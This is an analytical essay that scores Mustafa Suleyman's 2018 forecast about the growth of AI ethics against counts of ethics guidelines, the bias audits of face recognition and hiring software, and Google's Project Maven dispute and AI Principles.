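# Mustafa Suleyman's forecast that AI would "gain a moral compass" in 2018

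## What did Suleyman predict, and how can it be checked?

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the artificial intelligence (AI) company DeepMind in 2010. At the turn of 2018, the magazine Wired UK published his short essay *DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman: In 2018, AI will gain a moral compass* in its annual predictions issue. In it, Suleyman (2018) forecast that the study of AI's ethics, safety and social impact would become one of the most pressing areas of inquiry over the coming year, and that many more groups would start to address these problems. This subject is usually called AI ethics, and it covers how people should build and use AI systems, including the effects on fairness, privacy, safety and the distribution of power.

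A forecast is easiest to judge when it comes with a resolution criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether it came true, ideally set in advance. Suleyman gave none, so anyone who wants to score his forecast has to supply one.

### Suleyman's position in late 2017

Suleyman was then head of applied AI at DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, and his job was to bring the company's technology into Google's products. According to O'Reilly's *Mustafa Suleyman*, a biography from those years, he had dropped out of Oxford at 19 to help set up a telephone counselling service, worked as a policy officer for Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, and helped start a consultancy, Reos Partners. In 2016 he launched DeepMind Health, which built software for Britain's National Health Service. In the Wired essay he said he "started out as a social activist".

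He also had an interest in the outcome. In September 2016 the large AI companies announced a joint body on good practice, the Partnership on AI, with Suleyman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as its co-chairs (Conn, 2016, *Partnership on AI*). On 3 October 2017 DeepMind opened its own research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) lists two aims for the unit, to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. By 21 December DeepMind (2017) was citing the unit in its review of the year as evidence that it took responsibility for its work. Suleyman was therefore predicting growth in a field that his own company had just entered with some publicity. His knowledge of the field makes the forecast better informed, but he could also help to make it come true, so a fair count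 of new groups has to leave out any that DeepMind or the Partnership set up.

Suleyman's website dates the essay 5 January 2018, but it was probably in circulation some weeks earlier. MIT Technology Review's short response, *DeepMind’s cofounder thinks AI should get ethical in 2018*, says that DeepMind set up its ethics team "earlier this year". The team was set up in October 2017, so the writer must have seen the essay before the end of that year, unless the phrase was a mistake. Either way, the forecast covers 2018, because Suleyman named that year in the text.

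### The argument of the essay

Suleyman began with climate change, food supply and health care, complex problems that AI might help people manage. He then said that AI could help overcome economic inequality, or worsen it if few people share in the benefits, and that it could expose human prejudice or entrench it. Researchers call the danger of entrenching prejudice algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how well or how favourably a system treats different groups of people. He argued that getting the better results would take serious research into AI's social consequences and partnerships to ensure that AI works for the public good. He introduced his forecast with the words "This is why I predict".

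That step is weak, because research can be needed without anyone doing it or paying for it within twelve months. As evidence that people would do it, Suleyman offered a few examples and an "emerging consensus" that those who develop new technologies share responsibility for inequality, injustice and bias. MIT Technology Review's writer read the whole essay as a plea, summarizing it as what Suleyman "wants" the AI community to do. In its subheading, which BetaKit's newsletter *The AI Times* reprinted, Wired wrote that ethics "must be central" to AI's development. Only the headline and two sentences of the essay are about what would happen in 2018.

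In the middle of the essay, Suleyman criticises his own industry. Technology companies, he wrote, tend to replace complex value judgements with simple metrics that they can track and optimise. It is much easier to count likes than to understand what being liked means to a person and how it affects their confidence or self-esteem. If companies neglect such effects, he argued, citizens come to resent them and to believe that commercial gain has pushed their interests aside. He proposed new ways of making decisions that include the public directly, which he thought would be a radical change for a sector that preferred to settle problems alone or leave them to others. This criticism makes the forecast awkward to check, because a count of papers or institutes is the kind of simple metric he distrusted.

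He then named people he thought were already doing better. One was Tristan Harris, who had founded Time Well Spent, a movement against apps and devices that compete for people's attention. The movement was concerned more with phones and social media than with AI, so its inclusion suggests that Suleyman meant "groups" broadly.

His next example was AI Now, a research institute at New York University that Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched on 15 November 2017. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Crawford, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017) divides its work into four areas: labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and safety and critical infrastructure. Suleyman described the founders as "originally employed" by Microsoft and Google, which suggests they had left. But NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* lists Crawford as a principal researcher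 at Microsoft and Whittaker as the lead of Google's Open Research Group, so the founders of this example of independent study still worked for two large AI companies.

The last was the Partnership on AI, founded by Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Apple joined in January 2017, as did individuals from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), OpenAI and several other organisations. Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017) noted that these individuals' organisations had not yet formally affiliated. eBay's *Partnership on AI Strengthens its Network of Partners and Announce First Initiatives* reported that a later round added eight companies and fourteen non-profits, including Human Rights Watch and UNICEF. The partnership then had seventeen non-profit members and fourteen companies, counting Google and DeepMind as one.

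All these efforts were under way before 2018. They are evidence of a trend, but they cannot count towards the increase that Suleyman forecast.

He closed by warning that good intentions would not be enough, and that people still had to do the "hard, practical and messy work" of finding out what ethical AI means. MIT Technology Review's writer responded that the world would be lucky to get even a definition in 2018, "let alone a solution". That doubt is reasonable, but it does not contradict the forecast, because researchers can flock to a subject while they disagree about its central term. The disagreement may be part of what draws them.

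### Separating the claims

The forecast about inquiry is hard to test because of the word "pressing". A question can be pressing even if nobody studies it, so on one reading no count of research could prove Suleyman wrong. The word "becomes" helps a little because it implies a change over the year, and changes in the amount of research show up in the numbers of papers, conferences, institutes and grants. But AI research as a whole was also growing, and most topics within it would have grown without any special turn to ethics. A demanding test therefore has to compare the growth of ethics research with the growth of the field.

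Accounts from 2017 also differ on how much research already existed. On the day AI Now launched, Gershgorn (2017) wrote in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger* that anyone looking for academic or corporate research on how AI affects society would find almost none. Six weeks earlier, Legassick and Harding of DeepMind had called the same subject "a thriving field of study" and pointed to Julia Angwin's work on racism in criminal justice algorithms. Each description suited its purpose, since Gershgorn was introducing an institute meant to fill a gap, while Legassick and Harding were explaining why DeepMind wished to join others. If Gershgorn was nearer the truth, the forecast was fairly safe, because a dozen new groups would look like a surge.

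The prediction that "many more groups" would start to address "these issues" is more concrete, but it is also vague. The groups might be companies, since the sentence before it is about the responsibilities of technology developers, but the later examples are a campaign, a university institute and an industry body. "Start to address" is also easy to satisfy. An organisation could do so by publishing a page of AI principles, a statement of the values or limits it says it will follow in building and using AI, or by running a bias audit, which measures a system's errors separately for different groups of people. These take very different amounts of work, so it seems wrong to count them equally.

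Suleyman also stated a condition and an aim, which can be mistaken for predictions. He wrote that progress "requires" new ways of deciding that include the public, but did not say that anyone would meet this condition in 2018. He also wrote that the Partnership's design would let technologists and activists take part "on an equal footing". On paper, this aim has some substance. Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* reported that Horvitz had promised a balanced board at the outset. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* summarises the bylaws, under which companies and non-profits hold equal numbers of board seats. The first board had six of each. However, the companies provided the original multi-year grants, and the directors do not decide the content of individual projects. A civil liberties lawyer on the board has an equal vote on the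 Partnership's strategy but no vote on what Google or Amazon builds.

The headline is the strongest claim and the one with the least support in the text. Editors often write magazine headlines, and it is not known who wrote this one, though Suleyman reproduces it on his own site. Taken literally, it means that machines would acquire moral judgement, an idea that does not appear in the essay. More charitably, it means that the companies building AI would begin to be guided by ethical commitments, but Suleyman did not predict that either. In the essay, he wrote nothing about companies behaving better in 2018, did not use the words "fairness" or "accountability", and did not mention governments, regulators or law. He returned to the theme in *The Economist* in September 2018 with *AI offers a unique opportunity for social progress*. The line under that title was still conditional: AI would do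 good only if people held it to the highest ethical standards.

The table gives each statement an easy test and a hard one.

| Statement | Kind | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study of AI's ethics, safety and social impact becomes "one of the most pressing areas of inquiry" | Forecast | More papers, conferences and institutes on the subject in 2018 than in 2017 | This work grows faster than AI research as a whole |
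| "Many more groups" start to address inequality, injustice and bias | Forecast | More organisations take up these subjects in 2018 than in 2017, even if they only publish principles | Many of the newcomers do research, run audits or change products, and owe their existence to neither DeepMind nor the Partnership |
| New ways of deciding include the public directly | Condition for progress | An AI company consults members of the public about a decision | Members of the public can alter or stop the decision |
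| Activists and technologists take part in the Partnership "on an equal footing" | Aim | Equal numbers of board seats | Non-profit members can get a company to change its conduct |
| "AI will gain a moral compass" | Headline | Large AI developers adopt written limits on what they will build | A developer gives up business because of its limits, and keeps to them later |

These tests were written in 2026, when the events of 2018 were well known, and anyone who writes a test after the fact can shape it to produce a favoured answer. Using two thresholds partly guards against this, because a claim that passes both or fails both gets the same verdict whichever threshold is chosen. If a claim passes only the easier one, the verdict depends on how much the reader thinks Suleyman promised.

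### Two other forecasts from January 2018

Vagueness of this kind is common in New Year predictions, and it helps the forecaster. The technology columnist Cringely (2019) admitted, when he marked his own list in *Looking back at 2018 predictions, Bob was somehow 70 percent correct*, that success is easier to claim "if your goal is vague".

The roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to avoid this. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and complained that pundits bore no responsibility for being right or wrong. In his list, "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2018" means by that year, and "NIML", not in my lifetime, means not before 2050. Most of the predictions concern machines, but one resembles Suleyman's forecast because it is about what people would pay attention to. Brooks predicted that by 2018 the technical press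 would start reporting on the limits of deep learning, the dominant method in AI, and a reader can check this by looking for the articles.

Brooks has since marked his predictions every year as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, July 2026), he scored seven more items ahead of their dates, which left 19 open, and retired the long tables. Predictions with fixed dates can still be hard to score. He had predicted driverless taxis in 50 large American cities no earlier than 2028, by which he meant cars that drive themselves. Waymo's taxis carry no driver, but people can intervene remotely and give the car instructions. Brooks decided to count such services, and has added a category of "hemming and hawing" for cases where companies deliver something that resembles the prediction but isn't what everyone had expected. The phrase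 "address these issues" needs a good deal more interpretation than "driverless taxi".

Azeem Azhar, a London analyst who writes the newsletter Exponential View, made a prediction on the same subject. In *18 technology predictions for 2018*, Azhar (2018) wrote that sensible boards, "prompted by legislators, regulators and activists", would make ethical AI a "top-table issue". This is hard to check because he didn't say how many boards would do so, and any board that ignored the subject could be dismissed as not sensible. But unlike Suleyman, he named who would act and what would make them act. Azhar was also more suspicious of motives. He expected Silicon Valley to hire outsiders to repair its political culture, "or, more likely, just for the optics".

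The two men therefore disagreed about causes, even where they expected similar events. Suleyman put his hopes in well-meaning people inside the industry and the alliances they were forming with campaigners, while Azhar expected companies to change under outside pressure. A company that adopted ethical limits in 2018 would seem to fit both forecasts. Only the order of events before the decision could show which man had understood the industry better.

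## Did the study of AI's social effects grow in 2018, and what did it find?

More organisations published statements on AI ethics in 2018 than in any earlier year, but the number had grown faster in 2017. This bears on Suleyman's forecasts about inquiry and new groups. He correctly predicted the direction, but the rise had begun before he wrote.

### Ethics guidelines, year by year

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched link directories and Google for documents in which institutions set out ethical principles for AI, then followed the references in each document to find more. They ended with 84 and recorded the type of issuer and, where they could, the date of each. Sorting their list by year gives these totals.

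| Period | All documents | Documents from companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 4 | 0 |
| 2016 | 6 | 0 |
| 2017 | 24 | 4 |
| 2018 | 36 | 11 |
| January to April 2019 | 6 | 1 |
| Undated | 8 | 3 |

The total for 2018 is the highest, even if all eight undated documents came from 2017. But the number of documents quadrupled in 2017 and rose by only half in 2018. Thirteen of the 24 documents from 2017 appeared between September and December, around the time Suleyman was writing. A full year at that pace would have produced 39, so a forecast of no change from late 2017 would have been close to the actual total of 36. The comparison is rough because more of these documents seem to appear in autumn; 17 of those from 2018 also appeared from September on.

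Companies accounted for more than half of the increase in 2018, publishing 11 documents, up from 4 in 2017. Some of the 11 came from repeat publishers, since IBM published twice that year and Intel and Microsoft had each published in 2017. But eight companies joined the list in 2018, twice as many as in 2017: Deutsche Telekom, Google, IBM, SAP, Sony, Telefónica, Tieto and Unity.

Suleyman forecast that more groups would take up the subject, which a count of documents can only approximate. Excluding repeat documents by IBM, Intel, Microsoft and AI Now, the New York institute he had praised, leaves 32 documents from 2018 and 23 from 2017. Neither DeepMind nor the Partnership on AI issued any of the 32, though DeepMind's owner, Google, issued one. On this evidence, more groups did take up the subject, most of them without the backing of Suleyman's organisations. The count doesn't show whether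 they then did any research.

The list also lacks documents available only in Chinese, because Jobin and colleagues read only those in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. They excluded academic articles, blog posts and laws. They stopped searching on 23 April 2019, too early to tell whether 2018 was a peak or growth continued.

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) publishes a yearly collection of data about the field. Its *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) uses a tally by the AI Ethics Lab in Boston, which found 117 documents on AI principles from 2015 to 2020. For these documents, 2018 was "the clear high-water mark" among technology companies, as it was among various government agencies in Britain, Australia and the European Union. So if Suleyman had technology companies in mind, he chose the right year.

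The guidelines also suggest which problems the new groups cared about. Transparency appears in 73 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues analysed, and justice and fairness in 68, though no principle appears in all of them. Solidarity, which includes calls for a strong social safety net and for sharing the gains from AI, appears in only six. Few groups seem to have taken up Suleyman's warning that AI could worsen economic inequality, although some dealt with the sharing of benefits under fairness. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits to make AI more transparent, while companies more often suggested technical solutions.

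### Conferences and papers

Research on AI's social effects is closer to what Suleyman meant by "inquiry", and it gained two conferences in early 2018. One was the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (then FAT*, now FAccT), which the Association for Computing Machinery runs. The other was the conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Researchers had previously presented this work mostly at workshops or general AI conferences.

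The new conferences count in favour of the forecast, but they drew on earlier work. Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, a group with almost the same name as FAT*, had published principles for accountable algorithms in November 2016. The best-known paper from the first FAT* meeting, *Gender Shades* by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), reports tests from April and May 2017. Anyone close to the field in December 2017 would have known that a new conference was about to meet and that researchers had papers ready for it.

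The general AI conferences changed much less. Researchers at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil searched for ethics-related words in the titles of papers at leading conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics. Using their data, Stanford HAI reported that the number of papers with such titles more than doubled between 2015 and 2020, but that the average number at the large conferences stayed low.

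A harder test of the forecast is whether ethics research grew faster than AI research as a whole. Over the same five years, the number of AI papers on the field's main preprint server rose from 5,478 to 34,736, more than sixfold. If ethics papers only doubled in that time, their share fell by about two thirds. The comparison is imperfect, because the ethics count comes from conferences and the overall count from a server that researchers were increasingly using. A search of titles also misses ethics papers that use other words, and the new specialist conferences probably drew some authors away from the general ones. The figures also cover five years, so they cannot show what happened in 2018 alone. Still, nothing in them suggests that ethics research was growing faster than the rest of the field, and the forecast probably fails this test.

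The subject got more attention at large conferences later. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the biggest, first asked authors to submit a statement on the broader impact of their work. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) counts 1,278 papers on responsible AI at leading conferences in 2024, up from 992 in 2023, and describes a steady rise since 2019. "Responsible AI" includes safety, fairness, transparency and governance, so these totals are not comparable with those from the search of titles.

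Developers have been slower than researchers. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), almost all leading developers publish their models' scores on capability tests, but few publish scores on responsible-AI tests. There is also no standard data for tracking fairness over time. The gap is striking because two researchers showed in 2017 how to measure one kind of unfairness with a set of photographs and access to software that anyone could try.

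### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, of the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, studied software that labels photographed faces as male or female. They first examined the photographs that developers used to test it. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of the subjects in two widely used collections, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one of them. A system could fail badly on these women and still get a high overall score.

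Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and covered a wide range of skin colour. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the first three points "lighter" and the rest "darker". They then ran the portraits through commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the share of each group that the software mislabelled.

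| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's system was wrong about more than one in three darker-skinned women and one in 300 lighter-skinned men. The overall figures don't show this gap or how skin colour and sex combine. Face++, for instance, did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, but almost as badly as IBM on darker-skinned women.

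To check whether lower-quality photographs of Africans explained the results, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were about as sharp as the European ones and included people of many skin colours. They found the same pattern. Microsoft's system made mistakes only on darker-skinned women, getting 23.8% of them wrong. The researchers were more cautious about the cause, suggesting that darker skin might go along with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

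In December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that didn't name any of them, and two months later they published it with the names. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the paper, in time for Buolamwini to present the new results alongside the old ones. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and presented the results in *Actionable Auditing* at the second AIES conference. All three systems had improved, most of all on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's gap in error rates between the best and worst group had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5, and Face++'s had shrunk to 3.6. IBM's gap was still 16.7 points, down from 34.4. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and software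 from Kairos, a smaller American firm, misclassified 22.5%.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that naming companies makes them act, because nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how quickly they were improving without an audit. The companies' own announcements are more convincing, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they released their new versions. In this case, the pressure came mainly from outside, as Azhar had expected, although one of the two auditors worked for one of the audited companies.

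It is less clear how far the improvement extended. A company could have used the information in the paper to rebuild the set of portraits and tune its software to them. Labelling a face as male or female is also a different task from deciding whose face it is. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms on checking people's identities, some wrongly matched Asian and African American faces up to 100 times as often as white ones.

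IBM's own test of its new software also gave a much better result than the outside audit, with an error rate of 3.46% rather than 16.97% for darker-skinned women. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. A dispute involving Amazon had broken out over the same kind of confidence threshold in July 2018.

### Amazon's Rekognition and the members of Congress

In 2018, Amazon was promoting its face-comparison service, Rekognition, to police forces. That July, Jacob Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, described a test of the service in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (2018). The ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them for every member of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. The test cost $12.33.

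Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Congress had 535 members, so the software falsely matched roughly one in ten members of colour and one in 25 of the others. The numbers are small enough that a few matches either way would change the ratio. But the result is consistent with *Gender Shades*, and the task was much closer to police work.

Amazon objected that the ACLU had left Rekognition's match threshold at the default of 80%. Rekognition scores how similar two faces are and reports a match only if the score passes this threshold, which the customer can change. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. In Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), an Amazon spokesperson called 80% acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" and said that the company guided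 police to use at least 95%. A day after the test came out, Matt Wood, who managed AI at Amazon's cloud business, recommended 99% for police work in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Amazon also reran the search against a larger set of photographs and reported no false matches.

The objection is valid, since a test at 80% cannot show how often the software would be wrong at 99%, but Amazon had chosen the 80% default and had earlier given police different advice. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* cites instructions that Amazon published with Washington County, Oregon, in June 2017, which explained how to search arrest photographs with Rekognition and set the threshold at 85%. Police who followed them would have used a setting closer to the ACLU's than to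 Wood's. A rerun without false matches also doesn't show how many true matches the stricter setting would lose, and those losses might tempt an officer to lower it.

Outsiders found this fault too, but at first Amazon only changed its advice. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial injustice, it suspended police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and IBM left the facial recognition market.

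### Amazon's hiring tool

The other widely reported case of 2018 concerned a project that had begun years earlier. On 10 October, Reuters revealed that Amazon had built software to rate job applicants from one to five stars and had then abandoned it. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous sources who knew the project. They said a team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and built 500 models, each for a particular job or place. The models learned from ten years of CVs sent to Amazon, most of them from men.

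As a result, the software marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and also marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon noticed the problem by 2015 and edited the models to ignore those particular terms, but the models might still have discriminated in other ways. By early 2017 it had disbanded the team, partly because of the bias and partly because the software recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results close to random.

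Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. It kept a much weaker version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. One of Dastin's sources said a new team was trying again, with more attention to diversity.

Amazon's own staff found the fault in the hiring tool, and the company dropped it a year before Suleyman made his forecast. The story therefore shows what the public learned in 2018, but hardly what researchers discovered that year. It also shows how much outside audits depend on access. Buolamwini, Gebru and the ACLU could test face software because the companies offered it to anyone, but nobody outside Amazon could test the hiring tool, and a rejected applicant would have had no reason to suspect that it existed. At the time, the ACLU was challenging a law under which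 researchers and journalists could face prosecution for testing hiring websites for discrimination. ACLU lawyer Rachel Goodman told Reuters that the organisation was "increasingly focusing on algorithmic fairness as an issue", which is almost exactly what Suleyman had said more groups would do.

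## Did ethical commitments change what Google did?

In 2018, under pressure from its employees, Google decided to give up a military contract. It then published limits on the AI it would build. Because the limits came after the decision, they cannot explain it, but they seem to have affected a few later decisions. Google removed the most specific limits in 2025, however, and a year later it signed a much broader agreement with the Pentagon.

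### The dispute over Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google supplied software to detect and identify objects in the video. The news site Gizmodo revealed the company's role in March 2018, VentureBeat reported a month later. Google had tried to keep the work quiet, according to company emails obtained by The New York Times and described in Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*.

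By 5 April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Android Authority's *Thousands of Google employees ask company to drop military AI project* (2018). The signatories wanted Pichai to cancel the project and enforce a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology", according to the excerpt in Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. EFF, an American digital rights group, asked whether an independent ethics board could oversee the programme and veto parts of it. EFF said that DeepMind had committed itself to independent ethics review, but that it knew of no similar commitment from Google.

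The number of signatures soon reached about 4,000, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed their own petition. On 1 June, a Google executive reportedly told staff that the company would not seek to extend its work on Maven. Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June. Google kept working on Maven until its contract expired in 2019.

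Suleyman's part is harder to establish. Castelino's article from that summer does not mention him or DeepMind. When he left Google in January 2022, The New York Times called him a "key voice" in DeepMind's efforts to keep its technology out of military use, and said this had led to a clash with Google over Maven. Slashdot's *DeepMind Co-founder Leaves Google After a Rocky Tenure* quotes the passage, and Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* also says he was among those who resisted the work. Both accounts came years later, and neither shows that he influenced the outcome.

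Google's 2014 agreement to buy DeepMind ruled out military or intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, according to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whom Turner quotes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. In 2018 DeepMind also pledged publicly not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

Neither Suleyman nor Azhar fully foresaw how this would happen. Google's own employees got it to change course, which fits Suleyman's faith in insiders better than Azhar's expectation of outside pressure. Yet managers acted only after the press had exposed the contract and staff had begun to leave. Research on AI ethics does not seem to have mattered much. The letter opened with the belief that Google "should not be in the business of war", an objection that does not depend on the study of algorithms.

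### What the AI Principles ruled out

Google described the Principles as "concrete standards" that would govern its research, products and business decisions. They begin with seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses consistent with the other objectives. The Principles then list four kinds of application that Google would not "design or deploy".

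Pichai then said that Google would not develop AI for weapons but would keep working with governments and armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It would also look for more work of this sort.

All four exclusions contain wording that someone at Google has to interpret. The table applies them to the software that caused the dispute, which picks out objects in drone footage.

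| Google would not build | Wording that needs a judgement | Does it cover the drone software? |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Google may proceed if benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks | Depends on how Google weighs military benefits against deaths and injuries |
| Weapons and other technologies for injuring people | "Principal purpose or implementation"; "directly facilitate" | Yes, if the software mainly serves to choose targets; probably not, if it mainly saves analysts time |
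| Technologies for surveillance that violates norms | "Internationally accepted norms" | The software does serve surveillance, but Google names no norms against which to judge it |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | "Widely accepted principles" | Probably not, since analysing video is not unlawful in itself |

The second exclusion matters most here. Software may find the vehicle that a drone operator fires at, but a person makes a decision in between. Whether the software "directly" facilitated the injury depends on how much that person contributed. The same program could find survivors after a flood, which the Principles expressly allow.

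Under the seventh objective, Google said it would consider how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful use, and whether Google was offering a general tool or building something for one customer. Software made for a military drone programme would look worse on both counts than a general image-recognition service. A strict reviewer could therefore have quoted the Principles to reject Maven, and a lenient one to approve it. The ban on "warfare technology" that staff had asked for would have left less room for argument.

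Critics quickly objected that Google's pledge was vague. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, asked which weapons have injury as their "principal purpose", and whose norms would count when the United States was rewriting many of them. He also cited CNBC's point that the promise to "work to limit" harmful applications was weaker than Google's earlier guidelines. Google reportedly explained that it could not control every use of its technology. The Next Web's *Google's principles for developing AI aren't good enough* (2018) called the policy "broad (and useless)". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons, nevertheless welcomed the pledge.

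The protest changed who worked on Maven, and perhaps delayed it, but the military still got its software. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that the data company Palantir and other contractors eventually took over the work. Stanford HAI's 2021 AI Index records that the Pentagon requested $250.1 million for Maven for the 2021 fiscal year.

### How Google applied them

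Google linked at least two of its commercial decisions in 2018 to the Principles. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the Principles. It also said it lacked some of the required certifications, so it might have lost the contract anyway. In a progress report that December, Google said it had carried out more than 100 reviews of products and deals, and had decided not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through technology and policy questions. Amazon was selling such a service to police forces at the time, so Google probably gave up revenue by waiting.

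Other evidence from the company is weaker. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) says that more than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair bias in machine learning and more than 40,000 students had completed the fairness module of its online course. These figures count the people trained but don't measure whether any of them later built a different product. Suleyman had complained about simple metrics like these.

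Google's staff and executives ran the reviews themselves, so outsiders had little means of checking them. An outside council might have helped. On 26 March 2019 Google announced the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was supposed to advise on ethics, but dissolved it on 4 April. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Employee pressure had again changed the company's course within weeks. Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

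### Do written principles change behaviour?

The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 sets of AI guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020). He argued that such guidelines have no enforcement mechanism and almost no effect on the decisions of people who work in technology. For the second claim he relied on an experiment reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), so the two papers are not independent evidence for it.

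McNamara and colleagues asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine starting as lead developer at a fictional company, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The other read that it was based on the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full one. Everyone then read 11 short cases, most of them taken from dilemmas that developers had described online, and chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. In one case, a developer could either copy company data to a personal hard drive to work at home or stay late at the office.

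The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any case, for students or professionals. The result was the same when they excluded students who had barely looked at the background page.

This evidence is useful, but it doesn't show that a code has no effect. The groups were small, with 29 to 56 people each. In one case about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who did not. Even that gap was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the hard-drive case, almost everyone chose to stay late, so a code could hardly have improved the answers. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered at the company, which may have influenced their answers. Several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people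 had a code, while others found no significant difference.

One incidental result is more encouraging. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and none of them said they would write such software. Students who did not mention it were more willing. The researchers suggested that examples from the news might influence developers more than a code of ethics does, although students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

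The experiment also tested only whether principles change the mind of an individual who reads them. At Google, a manager could use the Principles to stop a product, and an employee could quote them in a dispute. The experiment couldn't measure either effect, because it used a questionnaire about a fictional company with no real managers, colleagues or customers.

Critics of corporate principles often call them "ethics washing", meaning that companies publish them to look responsible and head off regulation while carrying on as before. Google's record gives this charge some support. The company wrote the rules, interpreted them and could change them when it liked. A later edition, Google's *AI Principles*, keeps the four exclusions, drops the paragraph on military work and adds that "this list may evolve". But the withdrawal from the cloud contract and the pause on facial recognition are hard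 to explain if the Principles were only for show.

Defenders can also reply that a published limit gives staff and critics a standard to hold a company to. DeepMind employees used one this way in 2024, when they circulated a letter about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. Google had said that the contract was not aimed at sensitive or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. TIME reported that the employees replied that this did not rule out "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", the exact wording of Google's third exclusion. DeepMind's chief operating officer had to respond to the letter at a staff meeting in June.

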